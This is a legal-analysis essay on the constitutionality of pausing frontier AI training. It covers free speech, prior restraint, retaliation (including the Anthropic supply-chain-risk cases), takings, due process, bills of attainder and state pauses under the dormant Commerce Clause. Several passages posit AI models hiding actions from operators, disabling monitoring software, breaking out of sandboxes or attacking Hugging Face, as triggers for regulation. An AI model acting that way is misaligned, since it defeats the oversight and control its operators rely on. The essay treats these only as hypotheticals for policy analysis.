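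A general ban on deceptive models would not be much safer. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and a plurality refused to treat false statements as generally outside the First Amendment. This is a problem for the superintelligence bill, because its list of "precursor characteristics" includes the ability to deceive humans. The sponsors could replace this with something closer to the conduct that worries them, such as a model hiding its actions from its operators or disabling the software that monitors it. The law would then concern control of a computer system, although a model may do some of the hiding in words.

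Weapons are a harder case because instructions for making a pathogen are text, and officials usually test a model for this ability by reading its answers. Mark and Scher think there is a legitimate chance that courts would treat such tests as content-based. But they think a carefully written rule could survive strict scrutiny, because the Supreme Court treated preventing terrorism as an urgent objective in *Holder*. The Court also said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that narrow tailoring does not have to be perfect. As with vagueness, Congress could avoid most of the argument by basing the training rule on compute and applying the tests only to release.

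Exemptions can also create First Amendment problems. If a pause exempted models that an official considered free of political bias, the official would be favouring some opinions over others, and the whole pause would probably be invalid.

### Is a training ban a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after speech, because the public never gets to hear what the government has suppressed. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration 6–3. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat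 his phrase as the test for prior restraints.

The government did better in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered it not to. The order did not keep the secret, because a newspaper published similar information. The government then dropped the case, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so the order is a weak precedent.

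In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a licensing case, Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the licensing scheme lacked proper safeguards. It required a censor who wants to ban a film to go to court promptly and prove that the ban is justified, and it required any restraint before the court decides to be brief. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that officials who issue permits without regard to content do not need all of these safeguards, although they still need clear standards.

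Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium on development would "riskily stray toward classic prior restraints", and they consider a licensing scheme safer. This seems too pessimistic about a ban that covers only training. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government wanted to keep particular documents from the public. A compute threshold does not suppress any document, and it applies whether or not officials disapprove of a message. The Court similarly said in *Arcara* that closing the bookstore was not a prior restraint. But it also noted that the owners could sell the same books somewhere else, whereas developers under a national pause could not train anywhere else in the country.

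A ban on publishing research, unlike a ban on training, would stop people from sharing information. If Congress made it a crime to publish a paper on a more efficient training method, Mark and Scher think courts would treat the law as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show something close to immediate and irreparable harm from the paper itself, which would be difficult because an engineer who reads the paper still needs chips, data and several months to build anything dangerous. Supporters of a pause might want such a law anyway, since better methods let developers do more with less computation, but they should put it in a separate statute so that a court could strike it down and leave the limit on training in force.

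Releasing a model is closer to publishing than training one is, because the developer is giving something to other people. A developer that puts its model's weights on the internet looks more like Junger or Corley. The superintelligence bill would require approval before release, so its sponsors should include deadlines, published standards and quick access to a court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders may also need these protections when they forbid release, because the commerce secretary could renew a 90-day order.

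### Could the government use a pause to punish a critic?

Even if training is not speech, the government may not stop a company from training as punishment for what it has said. Courts call this retaliation, and to prove it the company must show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Two courts have recently applied this rule to Anthropic and reached opposite conclusions.

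The dispute began when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on using Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei publicly explained the refusal. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then designated the company under two statutes, so it had to sue in two courts.

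In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures at an early stage and wrote that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that officials had retaliated against the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the department's memo gave the company's growing hostility "through the press" as a reason not to trust it.

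The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin did not believe this. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it high security clearances. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the term would not have protected it. Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. But she thought that barring the company from every agency and forbidding contractors to deal with it went far beyond ending a contract and was an exercise of the government's power to regulate.

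The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed the designation under the other statute, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the main passage of Judge Katsas's opinion. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety and that the designation was a serious action against it, but he found "no causal connection" between the two. Anthropic had been making the same arguments since its founding, and the department still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The department acted only when negotiations broke down. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not address the First Amendment.

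The two courts were reviewing different orders, but they also read the same evidence differently. Lin took Hegseth's social media post of 27 February as proof that he was angry about public criticism. Katsas thought the post, despite its insults, was about a company that would not accept the military's terms.

The D.C. Circuit may rehear the case. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear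 the case. Until it does, the designation that Katsas upheld remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction covers the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

An order to stop training would be harder to defend than the designation that Katsas upheld. He reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the department to keep buying from a company it considered risky. Training a model on a developer's own chips involves no government purchase, so the government would need another reason for singling the developer out.

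The government might well have a reason other than the developer's speech for ordering it to stop training. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a new dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that the board could still win if it would have made the same decision had he not contacted the station. Likewise, the escape of a developer's model would be a convincing explanation if the developer criticised the President in January, the model escaped in March and the order came the next day. A judge would be more suspicious if the order came eight months after the escape and one day after a hostile newspaper article. The most useful evidence would often be how officials had treated other developers whose models escaped.

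An official could also try to stop the training indirectly by pressuring cloud companies not to rent chips to the developer. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association proceed with a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. That ruling would also protect an AI developer whose suppliers left after a threat from officials who disliked its views.

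Congress has more freedom than an individual official, because courts are reluctant to examine legislators' motives. Courts would probably uphold a general compute threshold even if several of its supporters openly disliked one company. A statute that named the company would be easier to challenge, partly because the Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial.

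## Would developers be owed compensation or a hearing?

Developers would probably get no compensation for a temporary pause on training that covered all of them, and Congress would not have to give each one a hearing first. But before ordering a single developer to stop a training run, the government would normally have to let the company respond, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

The rights to compensation and a hearing both come from the Fifth Amendment. It requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and it bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. A developer that wins a compensation claim gets money, but the moratorium can continue.

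### Two earlier shutdowns

If the government seizes a data centre and uses it for a few months, it has to pay the owner. It is harder to say when a rule that only limits what owners do with their property becomes a taking, because nearly every regulation costs somebody money. The Supreme Court has said since 1922 that a regulation that goes "too far" is a taking, but it has never set an exact threshold.

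The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the lake, feeding algae that clouded the water. A regional agency stopped virtually all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984, while it wrote a long-term plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that a ban on all economic use of land is a taking, however short the ban.

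The Court disagreed, six to three. Under the owners' theory, the ordinary wait for a building permit would also be a taking. Justice Stevens wrote that a court must consider an owner's whole interest in the land, including its future use, and that land recovers its value once a temporary ban ends. He also worried that if agencies had to pay for every moratorium, they would rush their plans or stop using moratoriums, and owners would hurry to build before the new rules arrived. Developers could similarly rush to start training runs before a permanent AI law took effect.

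The decision leaves room for other claims. The owners had not argued that the ban was a taking on its particular facts, so the Court did not decide whether 32 months was too long for any of them. Stevens also accepted that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought a long ban was like the government taking a lease on the land, for which it would have to pay. Justice Thomas, who joined the dissent, is the only justice from the case still on the Court.

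The other close precedent, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), involved a working industry that the government shut down. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close because it wanted their machinery and skilled miners for copper and other metals the armed forces needed. The mines had to stop new digging within seven days and everything except maintenance within 60. The order exempted small mines and let owners appeal if it caused them exceptional hardship. It lasted until June 1945. The government later estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won their claims for compensation.

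The mine owners lost by seven votes to two. The Court stressed that the government had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. The government had only stopped the owners from using scarce equipment and labour there. It hoped the miners would move but did not require them to. By contrast, the Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government had taken a coal mine, and owed compensation, when it seized and ran the mine in 1943 to avert a strike.

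A training pause looks more like the gold mine order in *Central Eureka*, provided officials do not use the idle chips themselves. But the Court relied heavily on the war in that case, writing that lost income was insignificant compared with the lives lost in war, and a developer would reply that the country is not at war now. The government could answer that the Court later cited *Central Eureka* alongside peacetime bans on a brickyard and a livery stable, which suggests that the principle is not limited to wartime.

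### A 12-month pause on a $10 billion cluster

Outside a few special categories, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal put a 50-storey office building on top of it. The Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station. It considered

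- the economic impact on the owner
- how far the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically invaded the property.

Mark and Scher warn that money already spent on a model might support a takings claim, but they do not analyse one. The analysis below uses a hypothetical case with invented figures.

Suppose Congress pauses all training runs above 10^26 FLOP for 12 months. A developer owns a cluster that cost $10 billion and should last five years. It had planned to use 60% of the cluster for training and the rest to run its existing models, which it can still sell. During the pause, it runs existing models on the idle chips or rents them out, but recovers only half their cost:

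$10 billion ÷ 5 = $2 billion a year

60% × $2 billion × ½ = $600 million

Suppose the developer also loses $1 billion in profit because its next model is late. A court might refuse to count that loss, but even if it were counted, the total would be $1.6 billion, or 16% of the price of the cluster. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use laws that reduced the value of property by 75% or more.

The developer could argue that its property is the right to train large models this year, and that the pause has taken all of it. *Penn Central* rules out defining the property this narrowly to make the loss look bigger. The owner there argued that the city had taken all of its "air rights" above the station, but the Court looked at the whole site.

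A better argument is that a lot beside Lake Tahoe is just as useful after a year-long moratorium, while a chip is a year older and may have better competitors. Stevens's point that property recovers its value therefore applies only partly to a cluster. But even if the pause made the entire cluster useless for a year, the developer would lose one year of the cluster's five-year life, a much smaller share than in the land cases.

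The developer's expectations give it a stronger case than the Tahoe owners had. People there waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so a few years' delay upset few plans, whereas AI developers plan in months. But developers have known since 2023 that many people want governments to stop large training runs, and some have asked for regulation themselves. A company that bought its chips before Congress took up the idea would have a better claim than one that bought them the day before the vote, though the date of purchase would not settle the case.

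The character of the pause favours the government, because officials would be acting to protect the public and would not enter or use the cluster. The developer's American competitors would have to stop too, so it would not fall behind them. For these reasons, the developer would probably lose. A start-up with no product to sell that had spent everything on one training run would have a much better claim. Congress could deal with such cases through a hardship appeal like the one in the gold mine order.

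A longer pause, such as the open-ended one in the superintelligence bill, would be riskier. Five consecutive 90-day orders under the FRONTIER Act would last 450 days, and a court might treat them as a single moratorium. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* declined to consider a theory about "rolling moratoria", so that question remains open.

### A permanent ban, or an order to destroy the weights

If Congress banned frontier training permanently, developers would cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986 for $975,000, planning to build houses. In 1988 the state passed a law that barred him from building, and a trial judge found that it had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a rule depriving land of all economically beneficial use is a taking unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the owner's intended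 use. Courts don't apply *Penn Central* balancing to such a taking.

The rule would rarely help a developer because it applies only to a total loss, and the Court said in a footnote that a 95% loss would not be enough. A cluster that can still run existing models has plenty of value left. The Court also distinguished land from personal property, such as chips. It wrote that an owner of personal property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless", at least if the property is useful only for sale or for making things to sell. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when the state banned alcohol, although his brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else.

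Developers whose assets have only one use could cite *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine the coal below. A state law then made that mining impracticable, and the Court found a taking because the law had nearly the same effect as destroying the right. A company that had paid $200 million for a licence to train on a publisher's archive, and could use the licence for nothing else, might argue that a permanent ban would do the same to its licence.

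An order to destroy weights that a developer had lawfully trained would be harder to defend than a pause, because the developer could not get them back. The developer would rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support prices, the department made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, and the growers might get little or nothing for it. The Court held that this was a taking, because the government must pay when it takes possession of personal property, just as it must for land. It said the warning in *Lucas* applied to regulation but not to appropriation.

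But the government does not acquire a developer's weights by ordering the developer to delete them. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees. The state let them keep the wood but did not pay for the standing trees, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit upheld Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster, which required owners to get rid of the devices but not to hand them to the state.

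These cases would help the government most if it could show that the particular model was dangerous, as the diseased trees were. They would help less if officials ordered a company to delete a harmless weather model because it had crossed a compute threshold. The government could avoid much of the legal risk by making the developer store the weights offline instead of deleting them. The developer could then use them later if somebody found a way to make them safe.

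Taking a copy could also require compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use and disclose research that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation for data it received while the law guaranteed their secrecy. It owed nothing for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because Monsanto then knew the agency could use and disclose them.

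Model weights are valuable partly because competitors do not have them. If the energy secretary obtained weights under Senator Hawley's bill and gave them to a rival, the developer would have a good claim for compensation. The government would argue that the developer had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling its model. In *Horne*, the Court rejected a similar argument about the right to sell raisins, which it said "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". To distinguish that case, the government would need to persuade a judge that frontier models are dangerous in the way that pesticides are.

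### When would a developer get a hearing?

Congress does not have to hold individual hearings before it passes a law. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing the owners. The Supreme Court allowed this because a general rule can affect too many people for each to have a direct say. A pause might affect only five companies, so hearings would be practical, but Congress would still be making a general judgement about AI. A developer has a stronger claim to a hearing when an official decides a question about that developer in particular, such as whether its model escaped.

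The developer must then show that it has a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he hoped to keep the job but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Mark and Scher infer that courts probably would not recognise an interest in a model before it exists. They accept, however, that money already spent could create a protected interest.

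That seems too pessimistic for a developer halfway through a training run, which has an unfinished set of weights and owns the chips or has paid to use them. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Court held that even a temporary loss of household goods, such as a stove, required due process. An order that leaves thousands of chips idle would probably require it too. A developer that had only applied for a permit to train would have a weaker claim. Mark and Scher advise Congress to say exactly when an entitlement begins, and to let licences expire so that no company acquires a permanent one.

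Once there is a protected interest, courts apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the private interest; the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Suppose an official wants to stop a run for 30 days because the model appears from its logs to have broken out of its sandbox. If the full 90-day run costs $140 million, as in the earlier estimate, 30 idle days cost about $47 million. The official may also have misread the logs, and the developer's engineers might show in an afternoon that they had authorised the connection that looked like an escape. If the model is no longer online, the official has little reason not to hear them before stopping the run.

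In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident unless he posted security for the damage. The Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was at fault. Mark and Scher think a frontier developer might likewise be entitled to a hearing before losing a licence.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong. A halted training run is more like the mine shutdowns in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Court let the interior secretary stop a mine immediately if it endangered the public, partly because the owner could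 ask for temporary relief and had to get an answer within five days.

A hearing may be useless if it comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found a due process violation because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last about 45 days, half the length of a 90-day training run. A court would want developers to be able to challenge an order within days.

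An official could therefore disconnect an escaping model at once, hear the developer that week, and then decide on a longer halt. Such an order would be easier to defend than one like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which required a licence immediately. Deletion should normally wait for the hearing, because a wrongly deleted model would be hard to replace.

### Could a developer call the pause irrational or unequal?

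Due process also limits what the government may do, however good its procedures are. Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court used this idea, called substantive due process, to strike down economic laws such as a limit on bakers' working hours. It stopped doing so in the 1930s. An economic law now needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a judge may supply a reason that Congress never mentioned. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court applied this test to uphold an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription.

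The Supreme Court gives stronger protection to some rights that the Constitution does not list, such as the right to marry. To identify them, it often asks whether a right is "deeply rooted" in American history. Mark and Scher see no such right to technological innovation, and training models with 10^26 operations is too new to have a long tradition.

Equal protection claims would face the same test, which is easy for the government to pass. A developer at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP could object that a rival at 0.99 × 10^26 may continue, but any numerical limit treats developers just above and just below it differently. Congress could also exempt small companies to spare them the cost of compliance.

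A developer singled out by an official would have a slightly better chance. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect Grace Olech to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot strip of access over her land, though it required only 15 feet from other owners. The Court let her sue as a "class of one" because she alleged that the difference was intentional and irrational. If a regulator stopped one developer after an escape and ignored an identical escape elsewhere, the first developer could make this argument. Mark and Scher advise regulators to document each company's failures so that they can explain why they treated companies differently.

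### A pause that applies to three companies

The Constitution bars both Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion. The Court has not decided whether companies can rely on the ban, but some appeals courts have let them do so or assumed that they can.

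Suppose Congress pauses training only at companies with more than $20 billion in annual AI revenue, and everyone knows that three companies qualify. The law could still be a bill of attainder even if it doesn't name them, because a court can look at whom a description really covers. But a law that singles out companies is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes them. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that took control of one former president's papers, calling him "a legitimate class of one". To decide whether a law punishes, judges ask whether it resembles a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the record shows that legislators meant to punish.

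The pause would probably survive a bill of attainder challenge. In 1998, two appeals courts upheld restrictions that Congress had placed on the regional Bell telephone companies by name, because Congress was trying to protect competition in markets those companies might dominate. Congress could similarly say that the largest AI companies have the most capable models and can best afford to stop. That explanation would be weaker if a small company with a rich investor could train an equally dangerous model, so a threshold based on compute would fit the purpose better than one based on revenue.

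Congress should also avoid writing a law that declares a particular developer guilty. After a leak shut down one of Consolidated Edison's nuclear reactors in 2000, New York's legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care and barred it from passing the costs on to customers. The Second Circuit struck the law down as a bill of attainder. A pause limited to "the developer whose agents attacked Hugging Face" would invite the same challenge. A rule that covered any company whose models escape, and let the company resume training once it had fixed the problem, would look much less like punishment.

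## Could a state impose its own pause?

A state could probably ban large training runs inside its borders, but developers could avoid the ban by using chips in another state. If the state tried to prevent this by controlling what its companies did elsewhere, it would probably lose in court. No state appears to have proposed a training pause. Several states and many local governments have paused data centre projects instead, which is legally easier but does little to limit training in the short term.

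### What the police power adds

A state's police power lets it forbid an activity simply for being dangerous, so it would not have to show that training affects commerce. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. California could ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP on similar grounds. The ban could easily cover a university that trains a model only for its own research, which is the hardest case for Congress to reach.

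The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to respect free speech, pay for property they take and follow due process. A developer could therefore make much the same claims against a California pause as against a federal one, with about the same chance of success. A governor or state agency would also need authority under state law to impose a pause, and some state courts are stricter than federal courts about how much power a legislature may delegate.

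States, unlike Congress, also may not discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause because courts apply it even when Congress has not legislated.

Courts are strictest about state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on bringing most waste into New Jersey from other states, because New Jersey's own residents could still use the same landfills. A discriminatory law can survive only if the state has a legitimate purpose and no other way of achieving it. Maine's ban on importing live baitfish passed that test in 1986, because the fish carried parasites that inspectors had no good way to detect.

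A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church, a company, grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. Arizona ordered it to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would advertise the state's high-quality fruit. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant, and the Court ruled in its favour.

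States also have limited power over business that takes place elsewhere. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made beer suppliers affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. Lawyers concluded from *Healy* and two similar cases that a state could almost never control commerce outside its borders, even with a law that treated in-state and out-of-state businesses alike.

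### What the pork case changed

The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs that could not lie down, stand up or turn around freely, or from their offspring. The producers told the Court that Californians eat 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs. Most of the cost would therefore fall on farmers in other states.

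The producers admitted that Proposition 12 did not discriminate, since California pig farmers had to follow the same rules. They argued that California was controlling farming in other states, and that the burden was excessive under *Pike*. All nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere, because nearly every state law does so to some extent. The majority explained that the laws in *Healy* and the two similar cases had protected local businesses from competition.

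The justices disagreed about *Pike*, and the producers lost by five votes to four.

| Justices | Did the producers allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Could a court weigh it against the law's benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, if the burden was substantial |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

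Five justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden, and six thought judges could do this kind of weighing. The producers lost because only four justices held both views. Barrett thought the costs would be widespread and fall mainly outside California, but she thought judges could not weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty.

Barrett's vote would matter in a case about AI. California would defend a pause as protection against cyberattacks and other disasters, and economists try to put a price on those. She might therefore be more willing to compare costs and benefits than she was in *Ross*. But she might also decide that nobody can estimate the benefits of a pause well enough to compare them with the costs.

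### Three possible California laws

Suppose California passes one of three six-month laws, each with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first bans training runs above the threshold on chips in California. The second bans the sale in California of access to any model trained above the threshold during the pause, wherever the training took place. The third bans companies headquartered in California from training above the threshold anywhere.

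The ban on training in California is the legally safest option. It treats San Francisco and Seattle companies equally and does not help local businesses. California would be driving work out of the state, unlike Arizona in *Pike*, which tried to bring work in. Developers could still train a model in Nevada and sell it to Californians, so the burden on interstate commerce would be small. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running petrol stations, even though all the refiners came from other states. It reasoned that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not a particular company's preferred way of operating in it.

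A developer could reply that the law would achieve little, because a dangerous model trained in Nevada could harm a hospital in Los Angeles as easily as one trained in California. This is a good policy argument, but it is weak legally because the developer has to show that the law's burden clearly exceeds its benefit, and the ease of moving training to Nevada makes both small.

California would have to define the ban carefully. If it forbade anyone in the state to "conduct" a training run, it might cover engineers in San Francisco who were controlling chips in Texas. The state has a reasonable claim to regulate what people do within its borders, but such a rule would be harder to defend than one that applied only to chips in California. The law should also specify how to count a run that uses data centres in two states. If it counted only the operations performed in California, a developer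 could avoid the ban by doing 0.9 × 10^26 there and the rest in Nevada. If it counted all of them, California would be using computation in Nevada to decide whether someone had broken its law.

The sales ban is closest to the law in *Ross*, because it makes access to California's market depend on how a company produced something elsewhere. The majority in *Ross* repeated an old statement that a state may ban the sale of articles it considers harmful to its citizens, so long as it does not purposely discriminate. The ban would be open to challenge if California exempted models from small local start-ups. California would probably win if it treated all developers alike, but *Ross* concerned what the Court called "an ordinary consumer good", and a judge might view an online service used nationwide differently.

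The sales ban would be easier to attack under the First Amendment than the training ban. It would keep finished models from Californians who wanted to read their answers, so developers could cite *Lamont*, the case about foreign propaganda in the mail. It also might not stop the training. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in profit in the United States over its life, and Californians account for 12% of that:

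12% × $5 billion = $600 million

If a six-month delay would cost the developer $1 billion, it would do better to train the model immediately and stay out of California.

The ban on California companies training anywhere is the weakest legally. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, considered a state law that gave artists 5% of the price when someone resold their work. The law applied if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. The court gave the example of a Californian who furnishes her New York apartment with a sculpture by a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The law would have required her to pay the artist, even though the whole sale happened outside California. The court struck down the law's application to sales outside the state and left the rest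 in place.

A California company training a model in Ohio is in much the same position as that seller. California could reply that the Ninth Circuit relied on *Healy*, which the Supreme Court later read narrowly in *Ross*. But *Ross* concerned sales inside California, and the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices had objected to an Illinois law that directly regulated share sales in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. A company headquartered in San Francisco does have a connection to California, so the state would have some chance of winning, but a trial judge there would probably follow *Sam Francis*.

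A developer could also cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996). BMW had sold a customer a repainted car as new. An Alabama jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states. The developer could argue that a state with its own pause likewise could not punish it for training a large model in Ohio, where the training would be lawful.

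California might do better by attaching conditions to a licence. It forbids people who own casinos in other states from holding licences for card rooms in California, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to that rule in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). The state could create a licence for selling frontier AI to Californians and refuse it to companies that trained during the pause. That would be another form of the sales ban, and a company that did not want the licence could ignore the pause.

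The legislature could also combine the training ban with the sales ban. It should put them in separate sections and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

### Does AI need one national rule?

Developers would argue that states should not make these decisions. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and building a separate version for each state would make no economic sense. If California banned the sale of new frontier models, developers in Texas might have to follow a policy that Texans had not voted for.

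The Supreme Court has accepted this sort of argument before. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), it struck down a law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, because railways had to break up longer trains before they entered the state. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), it struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer lorries. Iowa defended the ban as a safety measure, but the evidence showed that these lorries were about as safe as the shorter ones the state allowed.

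In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the Commerce Clause to argue against state AI laws. It contended that bills such as New York's RAISE Act would burden interstate commerce excessively and were unlikely to make anyone much safer, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a LawAI commentary by Bullock (2025). Bullock considers the argument legally dubious. He notes that the Court in *Pike* expressly said it was not dealing with a safety law, a field in which it had long accepted local regulation. Whether the RAISE Act makes people safer is a policy question, and Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

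*Ross* also makes the argument for one national rule harder to win. The pork producers argued that meat from a single pig is sold across the country, so California's rule would raise costs for people who never dealt with California. A model that serves customers in fifty states presents a similar problem. The Court treated its older cases on trains and trucks as a special group about the means of transport, and suggested that producers who wanted a national rule should ask Congress, which can override state laws.

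But Bullock was defending laws that mostly require disclosure. A pause would cost developers far more than publishing a safety plan, so they could more easily show a substantial burden. Four justices in *Ross* would have let the producers continue their case, and Sotomayor and Kagan agreed that judges may weigh a law's burden against its benefits when the burden is large enough. California's ban on training within the state would probably still be safe. To defend the sales ban, the state would need solid evidence that the excluded models were dangerous. According to the Federalist Society's summary of *Ross*, Kavanaugh thought such laws might also violate other parts of the Constitution, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws.

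### State AI safety laws

No existing state law on frontier AI imposes a pause. Bullock describes California's SB 53 as a light-touch transparency law that requires the kind of safety protocols frontier developers already write and publish. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on developers but lets them keep training. The incident reports could, however, later give a state some of the evidence it would need to defend a pause.

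### New York's pause on data centre permits

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centres. The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. Applications that were complete before that date can continue, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). So can projects that need only local permits, or state permits that officials must grant to anyone who meets the requirements.

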